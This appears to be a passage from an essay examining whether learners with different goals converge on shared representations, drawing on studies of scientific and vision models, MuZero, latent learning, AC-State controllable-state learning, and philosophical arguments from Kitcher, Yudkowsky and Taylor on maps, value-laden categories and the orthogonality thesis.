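Models of matter offer a promising test of the hypothesis because they all describe the same atoms and forces. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some took the three-dimensional positions of atoms as input, while others took molecules written as strings of letters. Even across these different inputs, the models' representations were more alike than those of the best-matched vision and language models. Among models that predict a material's energy, the more accurate ones had representations more similar to those of the most accurate model.

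This last result is limited evidence about the effect of goals because the models were all predicting energy. It shows that learners with the same objective become more alike as they improve. The representations also came from the last layer before the output, where models that make the same predictions are most likely to be similar.

The training data also had a large effect. On materials like those in their training data, two models of different designs trained on the same dataset had more similar representations than two models of the same design trained on different datasets. MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules very well, but its representation was quite unlike those of other good models. At least for that range of molecules, a model can therefore predict well without learning the common representation.

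On unfamiliar molecules, nearly all the models did badly, but their representations were very similar and left out information they needed. The models now grouped by how they were designed rather than by dataset. Networks can therefore be similar because they miss the same information, so a high similarity score is evidence of a shared world model only if the networks also do well on the items compared.

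### The same data with different objectives

To find out how objectives affect what networks learn, an experimenter has to change only the objective. Suppose a photograph collection shows boats mostly on water. A network trained to name objects and one trained to fill in missing patches might both learn to associate boats with water because of the photographs rather than because their objectives required it. If the networks were trained on different collections, a difference between them could come from the photographs just as easily as from the objectives.

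*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) compares 64 vision networks on 23 sets of images. Each network was trained to classify images using labels, to learn from images without labels, or to match images to text. For each set of images, the paper measures how similarly each pair of networks represents them, then checks whether pairs that are relatively similar on one set are also relatively similar on another. The correlation between two sets was about 0.76 on average, so the ordering of pairs was fairly stable but far from fixed.

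The objective affected this stability more than the networks' design or size did. Networks trained without labels had the most stable relationships, and those between classifiers and image-text networks were the least stable. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions push a network towards particular categories, which fit other kinds of image poorly.

The networks trained without labels were less similar to each other than the image-text networks were, even though the relationships among them changed less from one set of images to the next. The study therefore shows that the objective affects how far a similarity score generalizes, but it gives only indirect evidence that the objective affects what networks have in common.

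Contrary to the claim that all good networks are alike, many pairs of networks performed well on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, but had quite dissimilar representations. On narrower sets, such as pictures of flowers, networks with similar accuracy also tended to have similar representations. The researchers think that varied scenes offer more clues, so networks can succeed by relying on different information. If they are right, a richer environment can make convergence less likely. That would count against the overlap premise, which assumes that rich environments force learners towards the same knowledge.

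Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate the effects of objectives from those of data. For example, only image-text networks were trained on the largest datasets, and none of those networks were trained on ImageNet. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) avoids this problem by using vision networks that share training images and labels but differ in design and objective. It tests which similarity measures can detect those differences.

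Some evidence suggests that objectives affect certain layers more than others. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* describes work by Bonheme and colleagues on variational autoencoders, which compress an input into a short code and then reconstruct the input from it. Versions trained with different objectives learned similar representations in every layer except those that produce the code. But all these networks had to reconstruct their inputs, so discarding information had little benefit. An objective that makes half the input irrelevant would be a harder test of whether networks with different goals learn the same things.

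### One world of cities and seven tasks

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) comes closest to directly testing different objectives in one world. The world is a map of 5,075 real cities, but the networks receive only made-up names for the cities, such as c_0865, and the answers to geometric questions about them. There are seven tasks, which include finding the distance between two cities, finding an angle, and determining whether two lines between cities cross. Every network has the same design.

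Networks trained on different single tasks arranged the cities very differently. Learning distances produced thread-like shapes, learning angles produced a sheet-like shape, and learning compass directions produced separate clusters. Yet for most tasks, Park could recover the cities' coordinates from the representation with a linear formula. The networks had learned much the same facts but organized them differently, so they had similar coverage without fully shared concepts.

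Park then trained networks on two or three tasks each and compared only those with no task in common. They were much more alike than the single-task networks, with an average CKA of about 0.85 in the later layers. The distortions that Gröger and colleagues found can't easily explain the increase, because the networks all had the same width and depth. Better performance can't explain it either, because the single-task networks in the comparison were also accurate. Park left out the line-crossing task, which no network learned when trained on it alone. The result supports the idea that fewer representations suit many tasks than suit few, and suggests that even two or three tasks can be enough to make representations similar in a simple world.

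However, the world's simplicity favours convergence. Every task depends on the cities' locations, which are the only facts about them. It resembles MountainCar in this respect. A more demanding test would also give each city a population and a climate, then train one network on questions about population and another on questions about climate. Park's results don't suggest that the network trained on population would also learn about climate.

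Changing the task also changed the training text, since a list of distances is different from a list of angles. The experiment therefore holds the world and the network design fixed, but not the data, so the results can't show how much of the difference came from the task and how much from the data. This may be acceptable for the argument about goals, because agents with different goals also have different experiences.

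### What MuZero's model is good for

The networks in Park's experiment answer questions and never choose what to observe. An agent's objective affects which experiences it has as well as what it learns from them. The game-playing program MuZero, for example, learns a model purely to help it choose actions. The model is trained to predict only rewards, the value of positions, and which moves MuZero's search will favour, not what the screen will look like next.

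He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained MuZero agents to balance a pole, land a spacecraft and play the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards that the learned model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards those actions would have brought. In the pole game, which has two possible actions, they tried all 256 sequences of eight actions from each position.

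The less likely MuZero was to choose a series of actions itself, the worse its model predicted their result. Even for MuZero's usual behaviour, errors grew as the model predicted further ahead. In the pole and spacecraft games, models from early in training also gave poor estimates of how well the agent's later, better policies would perform. An agent with such a model may be unable to find a good strategy by planning, because the model doesn't predict that the strategy will do well.

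A planning test confirmed this. MuZero normally concentrates its search on moves that a separate part of the network rates highly. When the search instead weighted all moves equally, planning with the learned model worked to some extent in the pole game and failed completely in the other two. The guidance seems to help partly by keeping the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

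MuZero's model is therefore hard to reuse, even for new ways of pursuing the same goal. A new goal would usually call for unfamiliar actions too, so the model would probably do no better with one. But it isn't clear that the objective causes this problem. MuZero learned from its own games, and a model trained to predict every pixel of those games might also have done badly on actions that MuZero rarely took. He et al. suspect that predicting more of what happens would help when data are scarce, but they did not compare MuZero with models trained that way.

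An agent with a narrow objective can still learn a good deal about its environment. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) examines an agent that learned only from reward in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The researchers changed one feature of a situation at a time and measured the effect on the agent's estimate of future reward. The estimates reflected when the agent could collect a diamond and how food and water affect health. Like the agents that Letcher and colleagues studied in Reacher and MountainCar, this one had learned about things that were not directly part of its reward. But all of these things affect its reward, so the result supports the demand premise more than the idea that agents learn what is irrelevant to them.

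### Information that a network has but can't use

Rats can learn where food is before they have any use for that knowledge. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) argues that neural networks are usually poor at this. The paper's tests show that a network can store information and still be unable to use it for a task the network hasn't practised.

In one test, a network was trained on the full definitions of many secret codes and on messages written in them. Each code replaced 40 symbols with others. For some codes, certain symbols appeared in the definition but never in a training message. After training, the network could reproduce the definitions correctly. It could also encode messages with those symbols if the definition was in its input, but when it had to encode them from memory, it did no better than chance.

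A second test used facts that can be stated in two directions. A network that has learned "Plato taught Aristotle" can answer whom Plato taught but may fail to answer who taught Aristotle. The network in the experiment had stored such facts and, again, could reverse them when the original statements were in its input, but it couldn't reverse them from memory.

The third test resembled the experiments with rats. Agents learned to find objects in mazes that contained 20 objects each. In each maze, 15 objects were targets during training. The agents only passed the other five, which could be targets in other mazes. They were much worse at finding these five, even though they were also trained to reproduce what they saw. It is harder in this test to tell whether the agents failed to store the locations or stored them but failed to use them.

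The researchers then gave the networks access to relevant past experiences, such as the original definition of a code or an earlier trip through the maze. This nearly solved the first two problems and helped with the third, although the agents were still far from reliable. The networks also needed practice at using information in this way. Without training examples that stated a fact in both directions, for instance, accuracy on reversed facts was only about 12%, even with the right experience at hand. (Lampinen and colleagues made sure that each network received a relevant experience, whereas a real agent would have to find it.)

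The first two tests clearly show coverage without reusability. Like the Reacher agent, the networks in these tests contained information that they couldn't use for a new task.

The networks did much better when the facts had strong associations, because a network that has learned that birds have wings can infer that eagles do. General knowledge may therefore transfer between goals more easily than particular facts, such as an object's location in one maze. These networks were also trained to reproduce everything they observed, which rewarded storing information irrelevant to the task. A network that learned only from success at the task might not have stored it.

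### Changing the objective after training

Developers train most language models on more than one objective, first to predict text and then, for example, to answer questions or follow instructions. Comparing a model before and after this further training shows how much of its knowledge depends on its current objective.

Much of what a network has learned seems to remain after further training. Park cites several studies which suggest that this training adds only a "thin wrapper" around what the network already represents. In one of them, Samyak Jain and colleagues argued this from experiments with artificial data. If they are right, a network that switches from predicting text to answering questions keeps most of its world model and learns a new way to use it. The world model would then be reusable in an important way, because the network would not have to relearn the world for its new objective.

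A narrower objective can still alter a representation. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP, a vision network trained to match images with text, became less similar to language models after further training to classify images. Some of the resemblance evidently depended on the original objective, but CLIP didn't necessarily lose any knowledge. It might have kept the same information in a different arrangement, as Park's single-task networks did.

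Further training can also add knowledge that a network can use for only one task. Park took a network that had learned all seven tasks and introduced 100 imaginary cities in the Atlantic. The network could use these cities fairly well in other tasks if it learned about them from questions about angles, but only for distances if it learned about them from distances. Training on distances together with a second task sometimes gave worse results than training on the second task alone. In those cases, the network had not added the new cities to its existing map, and errors in reading off their coordinates were nearly ten times as large as when training left distances out. A network that learned about the imaginary cities from the beginning placed them correctly, so their location was not the problem.

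So a network with a shared map of old facts won't necessarily add new facts to it. Because Park mixed the original questions into the further training to stop the network from forgetting, the experiment provides little evidence about how much old knowledge would survive a complete change of objective.

Even if further training left all of a language model's knowledge intact, this would show only that knowledge can outlast the objective that produced it. Predicting text is an unusually broad objective, because the next word may depend on chemistry in one document, a character's motives in another and the rules of cricket in a third. Huh and colleagues therefore treat text prediction as many tasks at once. If developers later trained a language model only to give advice on pebbles, it would still know about kitchens because it had already read about them, so we couldn't learn from it what an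 agent that had only ever collected pebbles would know.

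## A shared core with goal-specific detail

A collector that had never read about kitchens might still know many things a cleaner knows, such as that dropped things fall and that wet stones are slippery. This suggests a more specific version of the weak conclusion, in which all goals require a common core of knowledge and each goal adds its own details.

An invented example shows what would follow. Suppose a world contains 1,000 facts. A hundred are useful for every goal, and each goal also has 50 useful facts of its own, a random selection from the other 900. Every agent learns the 100 common facts first and then the 50 for its own goal. If it still has room, it fills its memory with random facts from the rest. Two agents with different goals and the same capacity would then compare as follows:

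| Capacity (facts) | Facts in common, on average | Share of each agent's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 150 | 103 | 69% |
| 300 | 144 | 48% |
| 500 | 278 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |

At a capacity of 150, the agents share the 100 common facts and an average of 50 × 50/900, or about 2.8, of the others. More memory at first makes them less alike, because they fill it with different facts, so in this world a moderately capable agent resembles its peers less than a simple one does. Past about 316 facts they become more alike again, but their models are identical only when both have learned everything.

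The overlap depends most on the size of the core. If only 10 facts were useful for every goal and each goal had 140 of its own, two agents with a capacity of 150 would share about 20% of their knowledge instead of 69%. The overlap also depends on selecting each goal's details at random, since similar goals, such as collecting pebbles and collecting shells, would have more details in common. An agent with no use for further facts might also stop at 150, and two such agents would then stay at 69% however much memory they had.

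Two agents with room for 100 facts match perfectly only if both learn the common facts first. If each learned its 150 useful facts in random order, they would share only about 46%. An agent that doesn't know its goal yet has a good reason to start with the common facts, but an agent with one known goal doesn't, because its own 50 facts are just as useful to it.

The example also assumes that some facts are useful for every goal and that both agents would divide the world into the same facts. Both assumptions are open to question.

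### What an agent can control

One candidate for the core is the part of the world that the agent can affect. An agent has to act to get whatever it wants, so it has reason to know what its actions do.

Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, describe an agent walking past a pond in a park. Its camera picks up ducks, ripples and changing light, but the agent controls only its own position. They divide the state into an *endogenous* part $s$, here the position, and an *exogenous* part $\xi$, which the agent can't affect and which has no effect on $s$. The transition function then splits in two:

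$$T(s',\xi' \mid s,\xi,a) = T(s' \mid s,a)\;T_\xi(\xi' \mid \xi)$$

An agent that models only the first factor saves a lot of effort. With 100 positions and 1,000 arrangements of ducks, the full state has 100,000 possible values, while the endogenous state has 100. The data that Efroni and colleagues' method needs grows with the number of endogenous states but doesn't directly depend on the number of exogenous states.

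An agent has to work out for itself which part is which. Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, propose a method called AC-State, which needs no rewards. The learner takes one observation, $x_t$, and another from $k$ steps later, $x_{t+k}$, and tries to predict the first action it took in between. It uses an encoder $f$, which replaces each observation with one of a limited number of codes, and it adjusts the encoder to make the average of

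$$-\log P(a_t \mid f(x_t), f(x_{t+k}), k)$$

as small as possible. Of all the encoders that do this equally well, the ideal choice is the one with the fewest codes. The ducks don't help to predict what the agent did, so this encoder leaves them out.

A learner that predicts actions across only a single step may fail to distinguish places that matter over longer spans. For example, an agent might move around a circular path of nine posts, numbered clockwise and coloured red, green, blue in a repeating pattern. On each move it steps one post clockwise, steps one post anticlockwise or stays put. The colours before and after one move always reveal the action, since red to green means clockwise and red to blue means anticlockwise, so the learner could treat all three blue posts as one place. But suppose the agent starts at post 1, which is red, and is at a blue post after two moves. If it is at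 post 3, its first move was clockwise. If it is at post 9, its first move was anticlockwise or staying put. The learner has to tell these two blue posts apart to predict the first move as well as possible.

Lamb and colleagues found the same error in an experiment with a real robot arm. The arm moved between nine positions for six hours in front of a television, flashing lights and passing people. A one-step method merged three of the positions, as the theory predicted, while AC-State distinguished all nine. A second network, trained to redraw the scene from AC-State's codes, put the arm in the right place and left the television and lights blank.

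This sort of knowledge is reusable. In a maze where a third of the actions sent the agent back to the start, random movement never reached more than a quarter of the positions. An agent that planned with its AC-State codes, without any reward, reached all of them.

But the controllable part of the world depends on the agent's body. In another test, nine agents moved around nine mazes, and every observation included all of them. A learner that predicted one agent's actions learned that agent's position and ignored the other eight. Nine such learners, one for each agent, would learn nine different cores even if they all had the same goal.

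The guarantee also holds only if the number of controllable states is finite, each action always has the same result in a given state, and the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out permanent damage. It therefore doesn't cover continuous movement, the setting of *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026).

Goals can also affect what a model learns through its training data. The proof requires the agent to ignore the exogenous part while exploring, for example by acting at random. A walker who heads for the pond whenever the ducks are near breaks this rule, because the ducks help to predict the walker's actions. A learner trained on this walker's data might keep information about the ducks, while one trained on data from someone indifferent to ducks would drop it.

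### What an agent needs but can't control

Suppose someone wants to be outdoors when the sun shines and indoors when it rains. The weather doesn't affect where their steps take them, so AC-State would discard it, even though they need to know the weather to achieve their goal. Lamb and colleagues say that the controllable state is enough for the best possible behaviour only if the reward doesn't depend on anything else.

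The island's tide is a borderline case. No agent can change it, but it determines whether a search adds a pebble to the pile. Lamb and colleagues count anything that affects the agent's control, such as an obstacle in the robot arm's way, as part of the controllable state, so the tide would belong there. But the tide turns at random, and the proof assumes that nothing in the controllable state changes at random.

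*Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) proves that learning to predict actions isn't enough for every goal. Rakelly and colleagues tested this with a video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. The player controls the paddle but not the fruit, and a network that had learned to predict actions kept poor track of the fruit. Agents that relied on this network learned more slowly and scored lower. Rakelly and colleagues compare them to a self-driving car that runs a red light because it doesn't track the light's colour, which it can't control.

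Rakelly and colleagues also prove that, if reward depends only on the state, a representation is sufficient for every goal when it retains as much information as possible about how present states and actions lead to future states. But such a representation has to include everything predictable, whether or not it is useful. They conjecture that nothing smaller would serve every goal. If they are right, any smaller core will need additions for some goals.

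Learning to predict can miss useful things too. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, trained networks on small images with a patch in one corner that was light or dark at random at every step. An agent would earn a reward by choosing the action that matched the patch. Networks that learned without rewards, mostly by predicting their own future representations, didn't retain the patch. In the main test, someone trying to read it from their representations would have been right about 51% of the time. The patch was irrelevant to prediction because its present colour says nothing about its next one. (This doesn't contradict Rakelly and colleagues' proof, because here the reward depends on the action as well as the state.)

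When Pendharkar made the representation 64 times larger, accuracy rose only to about 56%. A network that also learned from rewards retained the patch perfectly and dropped features that didn't affect the reward. Even with rewards on only 2% of the steps, accuracy reached 77%. Pendharkar built these tiny artificial worlds to show that the problem can occur, so they don't show how common it is. But the results suggest that an agent may need only a little information about its goal to add the right details to a general model.

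Some recent designs use a similar division. *CausalDreamer* (2026) splits a model's representation into four groups, according to whether the agent controls a feature and whether the feature affects reward. *CF-JEPA* (2026) uses only the controllable part to choose actions. This protects the agent from distractions, but it would be a poor design for a self-driving car, which must respond to traffic lights it can't control.

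### Maps for different readers

Two agents who know about the same part of the world may describe it differently. In his 2001 book *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher compares scientific knowledge to maps. Brown (2010), in *Genuine Problems and the Significance of Science*, explains that Kitcher rejects the idea of an ideal atlas that would serve every purpose. Mapmakers have to leave things out, and what they should omit depends on who will use the map. Brown gives the example of a subway map, which distorts distances and omits most streets. It would be useless to a hiker, who needs to know about hills, but the omissions make it better for passengers.

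Kitcher doesn't conclude that accuracy is relative to interests. Kitcher (2002), in *Reply to Helen Longino*, argues that all accurate maps, true statements and well-fitting models are consistent with one another, even though there is no coherent ideal of a complete account of nature. He therefore expects agreement without equal coverage. (He adds that the theories scientists accept at any given time probably do conflict, since some are wrong.)

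Kitcher also considers whether some truths might be important regardless of anyone's interests. One idea is to count how many explanations each truth contributes to. According to Brown, Kitcher rejects this because every truth, however trivial, contributes to infinitely many. Defining the core as the facts that serve the most goals raises the same difficulty. As with the phrase "almost any goal", anyone who uses this definition will first have to say which goals count, and how much.

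The comparison with maps probably exaggerates how much people's knowledge differs. A map is more like a plan than a lasting store of knowledge, since a traveller can use one map today and another tomorrow. To read either one, the traveller has to know that stations stay where they are and that a line can stand for a route, and neither map includes this. People can therefore share a great deal of knowledge even when their maps have almost nothing in common.

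### Categories that depend on values

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of MIRI, argues that values can also determine what people count as one kind of thing. He imagines two poisons. One destroys a kidney, and the other destroys most of the brain but leaves the body breathing with a hospital's help. Many people would call only the second one fatal. Both poisons destroy organs, but people distinguish them because they care much more about their brains than about a kidney. Yudkowsky calls a category *unnatural* if its boundary depends sensitively on someone's values.

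Two people with different values could disagree about which substances count as poisons and still make all the same predictions about which organs each substance destroys. They would agree about the facts without fully sharing concepts.

The usual reply is that some categories help with prediction whatever a person cares about. Suppose the island has two kinds of bush that differ in ten ways, including how their berries taste and how well their wood burns. For each of the ten features, a bush has the version typical of its kind 95% of the time. Anyone who knows which kind a bush is can guess any of its features with 95% accuracy, so a cook who wants berries and a cleaner who wants firewood would both benefit from learning the same two categories. If the ten features varied independently, the cook would sort bushes by taste and the cleaner by how well their wood burns, and neither would gain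 anything from the other's categories.

Different goals are therefore likely to lead to the same categories where features occur together, as they do in plants and animals. But goals still affect how people treat doubtful cases. If one kind of berry is poisonous, the cook will treat an odd-looking bush as poisonous to be safe, while the cleaner will burn it either way.

*Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* distinguishes two ways values can affect a model. A person may want a model that performs well on the data they care about, or they may want the model itself to have certain features. In the first case, their values determine what they try to predict, but the world determines which categories predict it best. In the second, they might prefer a category that predicts worse. A merchant who wants to sell the poisonous berries would gain from a category that lumped them together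 with the safe ones. The reply about bundles of features works only against the first kind of influence.

### Whether beliefs and values come apart

The idea of a shared core assumes that an agent's knowledge is separate enough from its goals that another agent could have the same knowledge but different goals. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, doubts that knowledge and goals are so neatly separated in the minds of bounded agents.

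Taylor criticizes the *orthogonality thesis*, defended by Bostrom, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Yudkowsky's strong version adds that an intelligent agent with a strange goal is no harder to create than any other, apart from the difficulty of computing how to achieve the goal. The opposite view is that goals converge as intelligence increases. Taylor rejects both the strong version and the opposite view in favor of the *obliqueness thesis*. It holds that much of what is in an agent is a mixture of belief and value, so agents don't tend to divide into beliefs that converge as intelligence increases and values that intelligence doesn't affect.

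Taylor argues that beliefs and values can stand in for each other. Suppose a sailor thinks there is a 20% chance of a storm. Sailing is worth 10 in calm weather and −30 in a storm, and staying at home is worth 0, so sailing has an expected value of 2. A second sailor thinks a storm has a one-in-three chance but cares half as much about whatever happens in one. For this sailor, sailing is worth 10 in calm weather and −15 in a storm, so its expected value is about 1.7. Together, these two differences divide the expected value of every action by 1.2, so the two sailors will always make the same choices. Nobody could tell from their behaviour whether they have the same beliefs and values. Richens and colleagues could recover an agent's probabilities from its choices only because they knew which goals it was pursuing.

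This argument is about what outsiders can infer, and Taylor considers it one of the weaker ones. A sailor who writes "20%" in a notebook has a belief separate from any preference, even if nobody can infer that belief from the sailor's voyages.

A second argument concerns *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that a reasoner hasn't yet proved or disproved. It works like a betting market whose traders are computer programs. Two reasoners may settle on different probabilities for statements that can never be proved or disproved. These probabilities don't converge as beliefs are supposed to, but they aren't fixed like final goals, because a reasoner revises them when it discovers connections with other statements. One critic replies that a goal's dependence on an undecidable statement is just part of what makes the goal hard to compute, which the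 strong orthogonality thesis already allows for.

Taylor's third argument is that agents express their goals in concepts, and learning can change those concepts. Suppose a cleaner wants to keep the room next to the kitchen tidy, then discovers that the hut has more rooms than it thought, connected in a different way. It now has to decide which room it cares about, and a better map won't settle this. Physics has changed people's concepts far more drastically. Taylor doubts that there is a satisfactory general way to translate old goals into new concepts. Another critic objects that the failure to find one so far is only weak evidence that none exists. Taylor would change position if someone found one.

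Another objection is that the basic orthogonality thesis still holds, since a highly intelligent agent could have any coherent goal that it can state in realistic concepts. Taylor's claim is mainly about which combinations of intelligence and goals are likely, and nobody has measured that. Taylor roughly guesses that values come within 3 degrees of converging completely with intelligence. A commenter thinks 60 degrees is closer, and Taylor admits it isn't clear what the angle would measure.

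The obliqueness thesis doesn't rule out a reusable core. The cleaner with an explicit table of the island's rules is a small, bounded agent, and it can replace its reward function without changing the table. But its old goal may have determined which rules it learned and which things it has words for, and it would start the collector's job with that same table.
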